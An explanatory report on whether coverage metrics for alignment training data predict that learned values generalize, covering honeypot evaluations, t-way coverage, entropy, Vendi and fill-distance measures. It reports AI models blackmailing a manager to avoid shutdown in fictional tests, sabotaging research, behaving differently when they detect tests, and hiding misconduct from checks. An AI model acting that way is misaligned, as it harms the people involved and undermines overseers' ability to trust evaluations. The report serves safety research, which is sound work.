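# Do coverage metrics over training data predict whether learned values generalize?

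## What does coverage of training data mean, and what is it meant to predict?

Developers train large language models partly on examples meant to teach values such as honesty or respect for human oversight. A coverage metric measures how much of a chosen space of situations, rules or behaviors those examples represent. Developers who use such metrics hope that a dataset with higher coverage will produce a model that still acts on those values in situations the dataset does not contain.

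Suppose a developer trains a model on several thousand chats in which a user asks for something unethical and the model declines. The developer then connects the model to a company's email account and gives it a business goal. In the inbox, the model finds one message announcing that a manager will shut it down on Friday and another revealing that the manager is having an affair. Nobody has asked for anything unethical, so the model would have to recognize unprompted that threatening to expose the affair is blackmail. No chat in its training looked like this, so the developer does not know whether the learned value will generalize. Anthropic's Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in fictional tests of this kind. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Counting the training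 examples by setting would have shown the near-absence of tool use in advance. It is much harder to determine whether such counts predict behavior in general.

### Where values enter training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection, much of it from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but no settled way of treating users. Developers call all later training post-training.

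In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. For values, these are usually transcripts in which an assistant behaves as the developer wants, and the model learns to reproduce the assistant's side. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and shifts the model toward the better one. For example, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 such pairs to train a model toward a single value. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a reward makes similar responses more or less likely. The reward may come from human judgments or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs.

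Synthetic document training uses documents, as pretraining does, instead of chat demonstrations. The developer has a language model write articles, stories and explanations, then trains on them. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens (word fragments) of fiction about AIs that behave well, then fine-tuned it briefly on ordinary chats so that it could hold a conversation.

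Alignment data is the part of the training material meant to shape a model's values and conduct rather than its skills. It can enter at any of these stages, which complicates counting because it takes different forms. A developer can classify both the situation and the response in a fine-tuning transcript. A reinforcement learning environment has a situation and a reward but no fixed response to classify. A short story may have no user, so it doesn't fit a count organized by who is asking for what.

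### What developers are aiming at

An alignment target is a developer's written description of the values it wants a model to have. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target, not a claim about current behavior, and says it is usually written up to three months ahead of what the models do. It also says that training can never cover every behavior, because real use includes many unusual cases that appear only at scale. The October 2026 version therefore puts more weight on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values so that models can act well in situations their instructions don't cover.

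Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for its Claude models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version that replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic reasoned that a model needs to apply broad principles in new situations. Claude models also use the constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses and conversations where the constitution might be relevant.

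So both companies assume that the examples won't cover every situation. A target can also provide a list for measuring how much the examples do cover. Liu and colleagues began with a breakdown of Anthropic's constitution into 211 small statements and kept 66 values after dropping those that were vague, duplicated or hard to test in a single episode. Coverage can then be measured by counting how many of the 66 a dataset touches, though the count depends on the filtering as well as on the data.

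### What counts as having learned a value

Liu and colleagues take their idea of a value from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who described values as standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. They formalize a value as a function $V(d, A)$ that maps a description of a scenario $d$ and a set of available actions $A$ to one of those actions. To test a model, they build scenarios in which two values give different actions and see which action the model takes. Averaging the results over many scenarios gives a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the model follows a value.

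This report's working definition also relies on observable behavior. A learned value is a disposition to choose certain actions across a range of situations, and it generalizes when the model acts on it in situations unlike those in the training data.

The definition leaves out the reasons for an action. As OpenAI notes, a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations. The definition also leaves out what a model reports about itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe. A disposition covers all situations, but a test samples only a few, and the model may recognize the test conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment. On this definition,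 a model that behaves well only when it detects a test has not learned the value, though it might still score well on tests.

### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

A test is in-distribution when its scenarios are of the same kind as the training examples, and out-of-distribution when they differ in a way that matters for the behavior under test. Every new scenario differs from the training examples somehow, but most differences are harmless, and it is hard to guess which ones matter. Few people listing situations to cover would have thought to include the assistant's name. Yet in one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, where the model has a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

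That test, like the email case above, is a honeypot evaluation, a constructed scenario that gives a model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. Honeypots are useful for studying values because ordinary conversations rarely test a model's values. They are informative only when held out, meaning that the developer has kept their scenarios, and close variants of them, out of training. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published its account of the blackmail scenario, so that account could not have been in the pretraining data. A set of honeypots also has limited coverage. The ones in their study concerned blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and they state that a score of zero on these does not rule out harmful action elsewhere.

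### Coverage, and what people confuse it with

A coverage metric needs a coverage map, which lists dimensions and the categories within each. A cell is one combination of categories, such as "profit motive, research assistant, tools present". *AgentDoG* (2026) describes a map already in use that has 8 sources of risk, 14 ways for an AI agent to fail and 10 kinds of harm, for a total of 1,120 cells. The developers controlled how often each category appeared while generating over 100,000 records of agents at work. They used this data to train a guard model, which judges whether another system acted safely, so the project shows how to build a map but doesn't show whether covering it instills values.

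The taxonomy also goes out of date. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps the three dimensions but adds categories for newer agents, including approval bypass for agents that need permission to act and malicious repository files for coding agents. A dataset that covered all the old categories therefore has gaps under the new taxonomy, even though the data hasn't changed.

(Theorists of post-training use the same word for something else. In *The Coverage Principle* (2025) it concerns how much probability a pretrained model already gives to good responses, which is a property of a model and not of a dataset.)

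Coverage is different from the amount of data. Ten thousand refusals to help build a bomb may occupy no more cells than ten. In practice the two rise together, because each new example might land in an empty cell, so comparing small narrow datasets with large broad ones cannot separate their effects. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) held size fixed by comparing 36 sets of 20,000 instructions each. The sets varied in how much of a map of topics they reached and in how much each example had to teach. Together, those two properties accounted for over 70% of the variation in the trained models' loss, a measure of error in predicting text. But the test examples were general instructions from the same pool as the training examples, so this is evidence about in-distribution skill.

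A **diversity** score measures how different a dataset's examples are from one another, without using a list of cells. A diverse dataset can still miss important cases. Kutasov and colleagues describe their baseline reinforcement learning environments as varied in topic, but most had the same structure, with a harmful request in the user's message and little or no background instruction. A dataset can also fill every cell of a map and have little diversity, if the examples are near-identical sentences from a template.

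**Quality of responses.** Two datasets can cover the same situations with responses of different quality. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of artificial honeypots in which the assistant always behaved properly, and its average rate of misbehavior on the real ones fell only from 22% to 15%. When they instead used responses that reasoned openly about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. They found similar results when they repeated some of these comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set. A metric that records only situations would give such datasets nearly the same score. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) point out in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* that "quality" is a loose term. They sorted examples by several simple metrics, trained separately on the low, middle and high scorers, and found that the share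 of an example taken up by the answer was the most reliable guide to its usefulness.

Adding training examples from the same cells a test draws on raises both the coverage score and the test result, but the improvement may not extend beyond that test. Training on the artificial honeypots, which closely resembled the evaluation, lowered the measured rate of misbehavior but brought no improvement on a separate, held-out automated audit. The honeypot results alone would have overstated the benefit of coverage.

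### What it takes to predict

To say that a coverage metric predicts value generalization is to make a claim about many datasets. Those with higher scores must tend to produce models that behave better on held-out tests, and the score must add information that size and quality do not already give. In its simplest form this is a regression,

$$B_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 N_i + \beta_2 Q_i + \beta_3 C_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

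where $B_i$ is the held-out behavior of a model trained on dataset $i$, $N_i$ is the dataset's size, $Q_i$ its quality, $C_i$ its coverage and $\varepsilon_i$ whatever remains unexplained. The claim requires $\beta_3$ to be positive, and it requires the fitted equation to forecast behavior better with $C_i$ than without it, on datasets that played no part in the fitting.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a serious attempt at a related problem. They tried to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given kind of misbehavior, such as flattery or deception. Their benchmark spans 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, and they tested their forecasts on models and datasets that were both outside the forecaster's training. Accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because misbehavior increased in only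 about 22% of the test cases. A forecaster that always answered "no" would be right about 78% of the time but miss every increase.

The claim that filling a known gap helps is often mistaken for the stronger claim that coverage predicts generalization. Suppose a developer sees its model misbehave when it has tools, adds training examples with tools, and then sees less misbehavior. This is useful evidence about one cell, but the developer knew to fill that cell only because the model had already failed there. A predictive score would have had to identify the original dataset as the worse one before that failure, when many other cells were also empty and most of them perhaps did no harm.

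Coverage can also predict good behavior even if filling gaps does not improve it, because teams that fill out a coverage map probably also write more careful responses. Controlling for response quality reduces this problem, but building datasets that differ only in coverage reduces it more.

### Why anyone wants such a score

The main attraction of a coverage score is that a developer could compute it from the data and fix the dataset before training a flawed model. Developers now mostly discover bad values by training a model and then auditing it, which Chen and colleagues call slow and expensive. They also argue that repeated rounds of repair are risky, because the extra safety training can overfit to the tests that found the problem and may even teach a model to conceal its misbehavior. Counting cells takes far less compute than a training run, and the count doesn't depend on whether the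 finished model can recognize a test.

Outside auditors could also measure coverage. They would need a public alignment target and access to the training data, but not access to the model. Chen and colleagues mention proposals under which companies would publish their training data but keep the model's weights (its learned parameters) private. Disclosure about training data is currently limited and inconsistent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

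All of this assumes that the relevant information can be read from the data, which is hard to do. Chen and colleagues showed leading models 100 examples from each dataset and asked them to forecast misbehavior. Given one case where misbehavior had increased and one where it had not, even the best of these models rated the right one as riskier only about 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A purpose-built system reached 80%. It had a model rate how strongly and how broadly the examples pushed toward misbehavior, then combined those ratings with past failure rates, without counting cells.

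## How is a coverage score calculated?

The simplest coverage score is the share of cells on a coverage map that contain at least one training example. A small map might have three dimensions: the temptation facing the AI (profit, self-preservation or reputation), its role (research assistant, customer-service agent or company manager), and whether it has tools. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells. Suppose a developer has 9,000 training examples, 1,000 for each pairing of temptation and role, and all are chats without tools. Nine cells contain examples and nine are empty, so the score is 50%.

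The number of cells multiplies with every new dimension, so on a realistic map this score is almost always close to zero. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes 7,489 tests that engineers wrote for spacecraft software with 82 settings. Most settings had only two values, but all 82 together allowed about 2 × 10²⁵ combinations, so the tests filled practically none of the cells. The tests were fairly thorough by another standard, because for 82% of the pairs of settings they included every combination of their values.

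### Counting small combinations

That other standard belongs to a family of measures called t-way coverage, which Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply to training data. Let $U^t$ be the set of all valid combinations of values on any $t$ dimensions, and $D^t$ the set of those that appear at least once in dataset $D$. Then

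$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}.$$

In the example, there are 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 single values, and only "tools present" is missing from the data, so coverage for $t = 1$ is 7 of 8, or 88%. For $t = 2$, there are 9 temptation-role pairs, 6 temptation-tools pairs and 6 role-tools pairs, for a total of 21. The data contains all of the temptation-role pairs and half of the others, so coverage is 15 of 21, or 71%. For $t = 3$, coverage is 9 of 18, the same 50% as before, and a developer could truthfully report any of these three percentages.

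Software testers usually keep $t$ small because, as Cody and colleagues note, interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures. If the same were true of learned values, a dataset could skip most cells and still teach the right behavior, as long as it included every pair or triple. But the finding comes from conventional software, where a fault sits in particular lines of code, and it may not hold for a trained network.

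"Pairwise coverage" has more than one meaning. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, defines two versions. Total coverage is the formula above, while simple coverage counts a pair of dimensions only if all its value combinations appear. In the paper's example of four tests on four two-valued settings, total pairwise coverage is 19 of 24 value combinations (79%) and simple coverage is 2 of 6 pairs (33%). In the tools example, simple pairwise coverage is also 33%, because temptation and role are the only pair whose value combinations all appear.

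The developer also has some discretion over which combinations count as "valid". It makes sense to exclude combinations that cannot occur. But if the developer decides that customer-service agents will never have tools, that excludes three empty cells and raises cell coverage from 50% to 60% with no new examples.

A developer can also compare the training data with a second dataset, such as records of how people use the model. Cody and colleagues use a measure for this called set difference coverage:

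$$SDCC^t = 1 - \frac{|N^t \cap D^t|}{|N^t|}.$$

Here $N^t$ is the set of combinations in the new data and $D^t$ is the set in the training data. The result is the share of the new combinations that never appeared in training, so lower is better. Suppose customers use the example model with every temptation and role, and always with tools. Their scenarios contain 15 pairs, of which 6 never appeared in training, so the score is 40%. For triples it is 100%. This measure usefully excludes combinations that nobody encounters, but it also excludes rare situations missing from the records, which may be the ones a developer most needs to worry about.

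### Measuring how evenly examples are spread

All of these counts treat a cell with one example like a cell with ten thousand. Category entropy takes the amounts into account. If $p_c$ is the share of examples in category $c$, and there are $K$ categories, then

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \log p_c,$$

and dividing by $\log K$ puts the result between 0 (everything in one category) and 1 (a perfectly even spread). The example dataset scores $\log 9 / \log 18 = 0.76$. If the developer instead had 8,992 examples in one cell and a single example in each of the other eight, cell coverage would still be 50%, but entropy would fall to about 0.003.

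*Automated Safety Benchmarking* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to help choose items for a safety test of models that process images and text. The system adds one item at a time and scores each candidate partly by how much it would raise the entropy across the safety categories.

Entropy is highest when examples are spread evenly across categories, even if an even spread is undesirable. A developer may want far more examples about resisting shutdown than about rounding errors in a sales report, but that dataset would score lower than one with equal numbers of each. Entropy also doesn't account for similarity between categories, so two nearly identical categories count as much as two that have nothing in common.

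### Measuring distances instead of counting cells

Other measures use embeddings instead of categories. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. The distance between two lists approximates how different the two examples are.

Facility location measures how well a dataset $A$ represents a larger pool $V$. *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) uses it in this form:

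$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \operatorname{sim}(a, v).$$

For every example in the pool, one finds the most similar example in the dataset and adds up those similarities. Fill distance looks only at the worst case. Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, define it as the largest gap between any point in the pool and its nearest selected example:

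$$h = \max_{x \in V} \min_{a \in A} \lVert x - a \rVert.$$

*D3* (2025) applies the same criterion to language-model training by looking for the subset of instructions that minimizes this largest gap.

The two measures can disagree sharply about a rare kind of situation. Suppose a pool has 10,000 examples, ten of which involve tools. In one dataset, the best match for every example in the pool has a similarity of 0.9. Another dataset matches the other 9,990 examples equally well, but its best match for each tool example has a similarity of only 0.5. Facility location barely changes, falling from 9,000 to 8,996, while the largest gap rises from 0.1 to 0.5 if distance is one minus similarity. The largest gap is clearly better for finding neglected situations, but one garbled transcript in the pool can determine the whole score. Neither measure can detect a situation that is missing from both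 the pool and the dataset.

Repeated examples can also make coverage scores misleading. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) built datasets of 10,000 examples by copying smaller sets. With 100 examples copied 100 times each, the average distance between pairs was 0.634, the same as for 10,000 examples drawn at random. Most pairs in the copied dataset were still pairs of different examples, so copying barely affected the average. Facility location gave 1,000 examples copied ten times the same score as 10,000 drawn from ShareGPT, a collection of real users' chats. The average distance to the nearest neighbor was too sensitive to copying. It fell almost to zero even when every example appeared just twice, because each example's nearest neighbor was its own copy.

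### The Vendi score

The Vendi score estimates how many truly different examples a dataset contains. It needs no pool, only a function $k$ that gives the similarity of any two examples, with 1 for identical ones. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, put the similarities among all $n$ examples into a matrix $K$, compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ and take

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

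The eigenvalues sum to 1 and give the share of variation along each independent direction, so the formula uses entropy again, applied to directions instead of categories. The score is $n$ if all $n$ examples are completely dissimilar and 1 if they are all identical. A dataset with 90 copies of one item and 10 copies of a completely different one scores about 1.4, compared with 2 for an even split. Copying the entire dataset ten times leaves the score unchanged.

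The score depends heavily on the similarity function. If the similarity of two scenarios in the tools example is the fraction of the three dimensions on which they match, the dataset without tools has a Vendi score of 3.68, and a dataset that fills all 18 cells evenly has a score of 5.17. These scores are well below the numbers of filled cells, 9 and 18, because scenarios in different cells share some features. A developer who used a similarity function based on topic might find no difference between the two datasets.

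The Vendi score increases with variety, whether or not that variety is relevant. Ten thousand assorted questions about cooking could score higher than a carefully chosen set of shutdown scenarios. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality, because the score describes the variety within a set and not the set's relation to any target.

### NovelSum

Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum to combine the distances between examples with information about where the pool is crowded. It adds up a novelty value $v(x_i)$ for every example in dataset $X$:

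$$\text{NovelSum}(X) = \sum_{x_i \in X} v(x_i), \qquad v(x_i) = \sum_{x_j \in X,\, j \neq i} w(x_i, x_j)^{\alpha}\, \sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\, d(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $d$ is the ordinary distance between two embeddings. The proximity weight $w$ is $1/\pi_i(j)$, where $\pi_i(j)$ is the rank of $x_j$ among the neighbors of $x_i$, so the nearest neighbor has weight 1, the second nearest 1/2 and the hundredth 1/100. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$. If an example's three nearest neighbors lie at distances 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, they contribute 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.27 before any adjustment for density. The weights prevent large distances to remote examples from hiding a near-copy.

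The density factor $\sigma$ stretches distances in crowded parts of the pool:

$$\sigma(x_j) = \left(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{10}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_{10}$ are the distances from $x_j$ to its ten nearest neighbors in the full pool, and Yang and colleagues set $\beta = 0.5$. If neighbors are four times closer together in one region than in another, a given distance counts twice as much in the denser region. They reason that fields such as mathematics and code are crowded, and that texts with similar embeddings in those fields can still teach different things.

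NovelSum correlated closely with performance on general instruction-following tests (0.97 for one model), but its density factor, which gives more weight to differences in crowded regions of the pool, is harder to justify for values. A region may be crowded because it contains a lot to learn or because its examples are easy to write. In safety data made up mostly of refusals, NovelSum would magnify small differences between refusals and give less weight to differences between tool-use scenarios, which would be sparse.

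A high diversity score also doesn't identify what makes a dataset diverse. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, separate diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly examples fill them) and disparity (how different the categories are from each other). They built series of datasets in which only one of these changed, then checked whether 21 embedding-based measures ranked the datasets correctly. No measure responded to just one component. Average pairwise distance, the most commonly used measure, did worse than several alternatives, and the researchers advise against using it. On Wikipedia text, Graph Entropy had the highest average rank correlation with the true ordering, at 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score.

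They also found that measures based on an embedding of writing style could not detect differences in meaning. This is a serious concern for alignment data, because an embedding that mainly captures topic could place examples of a chatbot explaining an invoice next to examples of an agent with permission to pay it.

### How examples get their labels

Before counting cells, someone has to define the categories and assign examples to them. The categories may come from a human taxonomy. For example, Zhu and colleagues combined two existing safety taxonomies into 6 categories, such as privacy and misinformation, and 20 subcategories. They then used two kinds of AI model to match images to the category descriptions and check one another.

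Developers can also derive the categories from a constitution. Liu and colleagues reduced Anthropic's constitution to 66 values. To find out which of these could be taught with existing data, they searched six public preference datasets for pairs in which one response was clearly closer to a given value than the other. They could assemble separate sets of 4,000 pairs for only 49 values, so they dropped the other 17. This is in effect a coverage score of 74%, but it depends on the threshold of 4,000. If they had required only one pair per value, the score would have been the same or higher.

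Clustering produces categories without human labels. For one of their entropy measures, Yang and colleagues sorted the whole pool into 1,000 clusters of similar embeddings and calculated how evenly each dataset filled them. The clusters have no names, so a developer can't easily tell whether any of them matches "has tools and a reason to deceive". They also come from the existing data, so a kind of situation missing from the pool won't have a cluster.

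With synthetic data, a developer can choose the label before the scenario is written, by asking a model to write one for a particular cell and recording that cell as the label. The resulting scenario does not always fit the cell. Zhu and colleagues checked 150 generated items by hand and found that 140 matched the type of image-text interaction they had requested.

A few labeling errors can greatly change scores that require only one example per cell. Suppose an automatic labeler wrongly marks 1% of the 9,000 chats in the tools example as involving tools. That puts 90 false labels in the nine empty cells, about ten in each. Cell coverage rises from 50% to 100%, and every t-way score reaches 100%, even though the data still contains no tool use. Normalized entropy rises only from 0.76 to 0.78. Requiring at least 100 examples before counting a cell as filled would prevent the mistake here,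 and so would reading a few examples from each sparsely filled cell.

Such error rates are realistic. When Su and colleagues used Wikipedia topics as labels, they sampled 750 sentences and found that 17.9% were not about their assigned topic. One sentence filed under prisons described where the inventor of the handheld metal detector had studied. They argue that their comparisons still hold because the error rate was similar across the datasets in each series. That similarity does not help a developer who wants to know whether a particular cell is empty.

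Cell size matters just as much. If the developer divides "tools present" into email, web browsing, code execution and payments, the map grows from 18 cells to 45 and coverage drops from 50% to 20%. If the developer instead merges all the temptations into one, the map has 6 cells and coverage is 50%. Friedman and Dieng criticize methods that divide a space into a grid and count the occupied squares for the same reason, since someone must first choose the size of the squares. Coverage percentages are therefore comparable only between datasets scored on the same map.

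Ideally, a cell would group situations in which the model behaves alike, so that training on an example from one part of the cell would carry over to the rest. The wording of the categories is a poor guide to which situations belong together. Liu and colleagues found that similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other.

### Missing dimensions

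Now suppose the developer never thought of tools. The map has only temptations and roles, and the 9,000 examples are exactly the same.

| Score | Map with tools | Map without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 7 of 8 (88%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Pairs | 15 of 21 (71%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Complete cells | 9 of 18 (50%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Normalized category entropy | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Vendi score | 3.68 | 4.76 |

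Every coverage score that has a maximum now reaches it. The Vendi score has no fixed maximum, but on the smaller map it is now the same, 4.76, for this dataset and the one that includes tools in every combination. The developer would see a full map and have no reason to look further. This is close to the situation Kutasov and colleagues described at Anthropic, where safety training covered varied topics but contained almost no tool use.

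Cody and colleagues ran into the same problem with images. They trained a network to recognize upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. Its accuracy fell from 99% on upright digits to 17% at 90 degrees. Their map classified each image by which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how dense the image was, and which of 25 regions it occupied in a compressed representation produced by a second network. With all four dimensions, one of their coverage measures rose steadily as accuracy fell. Without the compressed representation, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because rotating a digit hardly changes its loops or density.

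The researchers had added the fourth dimension because they knew the images would be rotated and wanted something that rotation would affect. A developer preparing a model for unfamiliar situations would not know in advance what will change. Even with the right dimension, the measure that worked was the share of training combinations missing from the rotated images. A developer would more naturally compute the share of combinations in the rotated images that were missing from training, but that share stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle while accuracy collapsed.

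### Coverage-driven verification

Engineers who test autonomous vehicles also face a space of situations too large to list. In coverage-driven verification, they map that space along dimensions such as weather, road type and the behavior of other drivers, generate random scenarios across those dimensions, look for gaps and failures, and revise the map as they learn. Chip designers used the method before them. In 2026, an engineer who had spent years introducing it to vehicle developers proposed applying it to alignment.

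The proposed map has six dimensions: the type of temptation, what the AI knows, complicating factors, the AI's role, the severity of the situation and the constitutional principle at stake. Developers would begin with single values or pairs, as in t-way coverage, and randomize everything else rather than cross all six dimensions at once. Each cell would record its coverage, which is how often tests had reached it relative to a target, and the model's failure rate there. In an invented example, a profit-seeking AI chief executive has 23% coverage and a 0.5% failure rate, while an AI researcher tempted by reputation has 95% coverage and a 5.2% failure rate. Keeping both numbers is sensible because the chief executive's lower failure rate is based on much less testing.

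The same map would guide training and testing. Developers would write a few training stories for each cell, train the model, test it and assign each failure to a cell. They would train more on the weak cells and test again. They would repeat the tests after reinforcement learning on long tasks, which could undo earlier training. If any new problems were hard to fix, they would return to the version from before that stage, fix it and run the reinforcement learning again. Throughout, they would split cells that were too coarse, give more weight to important ones and add dimensions they had missed, such as coordination among several AIs.

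Suppose the AI chief executive sometimes quietly agrees on prices with a competitor during tests. Developers would first vary the details of the scenario to learn how widely the failure extends. If the map already has a cell for price collusion, that cell is under-trained, and developers would train the model on more stories about the whole area, not just the scenarios that failed. If nobody had thought of collusion, the specification has a gap, and developers must extend the map before they can fix the model. The engineer thinks these gaps are often more dangerous than under-trained cells, because they are obvious once found but impossible to list in advance. Vehicle testers look for them in accident databases. For an AI executive, the engineer suggests reading antitrust cases and corporate scandals.

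Adding dimensions to the map over time handles the missing-dimensions problem better than a fixed map does, but it makes the score a measure of progress on known problems. Developers usually add a dimension after a test exposes a failure or someone imagines one. Adding it can lower the score even though the developers' understanding has improved.

The proposal is an argument by analogy and reports no experiment. Its author is fairly confident about the claims for vehicles and less confident about those for alignment. A simulator can precisely set a physical fact, such as whether a road is wet, but whether a scenario tempts a model is a matter of judgment, and different models may respond to different features of the scenario.

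The author also identifies two weaknesses in the method. The first is adversarial behavior. A failure rate of one in a thousand is informative when situations arise roughly by chance, but it means little if an opponent can find the one bad case and use it every time. A capable model that is already misaligned could be such an opponent if it recognizes constructed scenarios or hides its conduct from the automatic checks. The method is therefore better suited to a mostly well-behaved model with unknown weak spots.

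The other weakness is that the number of dimensions may be unlimited. Random sampling can handle a huge number of combinations as long as the dimensions are known. But an AI that runs companies could enter any industry and invent new strategies, each with its own ways to go wrong, so there is no fixed list of dimensions to sample from. The author calls this perhaps the hardest problem of all, and suggests building a separate map for each type of business, organizing the map by kinds of harm, or sampling business types at random.

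In *C-Instrument*, Zhang (2026) built a similar working loop for a narrower task, training a guard model to classify requests to an AI as safe or unsafe. One side of the map lists harmful topics from a written constitution, and the other lists ways of asking. At each stage of training, Zhang tests the model on unseen examples from every cell, then adds data only to cells where the model is still improving, not to those it has mastered. If extra data stops helping, Zhang subdivides the cell. If a failure doesn't fit anywhere on the map, Zhang adds a new topic.

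In one weak area, privacy, adding 187 examples brought no improvement. Adding examples aimed at the model's specific mistakes, such as treating personal details about fictional characters as private, raised its score from 0.733 to 0.80. A count of filled cells would have been the same after either addition, because the area already contained data, so Zhang had to run the model to tell which one helped.

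When Zhang added sexual content as a topic, the guard learned it but became worse on privacy and discrimination, and its overall balanced accuracy fell from 0.944 to 0.916. Zhang rejected the addition, although it would have raised coverage.

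## When should wider coverage teach the intended value?

Wider coverage should help most when good behavior changes gradually from one situation to the next. A model that acts well in one situation will then act almost as well in a similar one, so its developer only needs a training example reasonably close to each situation the model will meet.

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for teams of simulated agents, such as robots that collect items from warehouse shelves. A task is one setup, with its own layout and number of robots. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its error on a task is how far its score falls below the best possible score. Suppose the trained policy has an error of at most $e$ on every training task, and every test task lies within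 a distance $r$ of some training task. Suppose also that moving a policy from one task to another never changes its score by more than $L$ times the distance between them. Then on every test task,

$$\text{error} \le e + 2Lr.$$

The factor of 2 appears because the proof switches between the test task and the nearest training task twice. Moving the test task's best policy to the training task lowers its score by at most $Lr$. On that training task, the trained policy scores at most $e$ below the test task's best policy. Moving the trained policy to the test task then lowers its score by at most another $Lr$.

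Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with $e = 0.02$ and $L = 0.5$. If every test task lies within 0.1 of a training task, the error is at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.12. If a test task may be as far as 0.8 from the nearest training task, the limit on the error rises to 0.82, which guarantees almost nothing. The policy might still do well that far out, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Even perfect training on the same tasks ($e = 0$) would only lower the limit to 0.80, while adding a closer training task would lower it much more.

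Here $r$ is the fill distance, so the bound favors metrics that look for the worst gap over metrics that average across a dataset.

Hidaoui and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied the average score on unseen tasks by 1.3 in one game and by 5.4 in the warehouse. When they instead recorded more play on the same warehouse tasks, scores on those tasks improved but scores on unseen ones leveled off. This is good evidence that task variety matters more than the amount of data for skill, but weaker evidence about values, because the agents' goal was the same in the training and test tasks.

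### Measuring distance between situations

In the theorem, two tasks are close if every action earns a similar reward and has similar consequences in both. Hidaoui and colleagues could not compute this distance directly, so they compared tasks by hand-picked features such as the number of agents and the size of the grid. Both this coverage measure and performance rose as they added tasks. This is weak support, because adding a task can never increase the distance to the nearest one, so the coverage measure could not have fallen.

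For values, computing the true distance would require knowing how good each action is in each situation, which is what the developer is trying to teach. The distance between embeddings is easy to compute but can be very misleading. Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to delete some old log files. In a second version, the request is identical except that a court has ordered the company to keep the files. The two texts are almost the same, but the right action is the opposite. If their embeddings are 0.01 apart and the score for deleting the files drops from 1 to 0, $L$ must be at least 100. Even with a training example within 0.1 of every situation, the limit on the error is then about 20, which is uninformative because scores only go up to 1.

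The smoothness assumption also has to hold for every policy the model could learn, including bad ones. If a model can tell two situations apart, it could learn to behave well in one and badly in the other, so the two cannot count as close, however similar they seem to a developer.

### Proxy goals

A model can learn to behave that way even if every training example is correct. This usually happens because the model learns a proxy goal, an unintended goal that leads to the same actions as the intended one in most training situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse searching a maze for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner will skillfully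 navigate there in a new maze, even when the cheese is somewhere else. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a model's skill carries over to a new situation but the intended goal does not.

The same thing could happen with honesty. Suppose a developer wants a model to write accurate reports, but the model learns to write reports that please the reader. Both goals lead to the same report when the news is good. Bad news creates a distinguishing situation because the two goals then lead to different reports.

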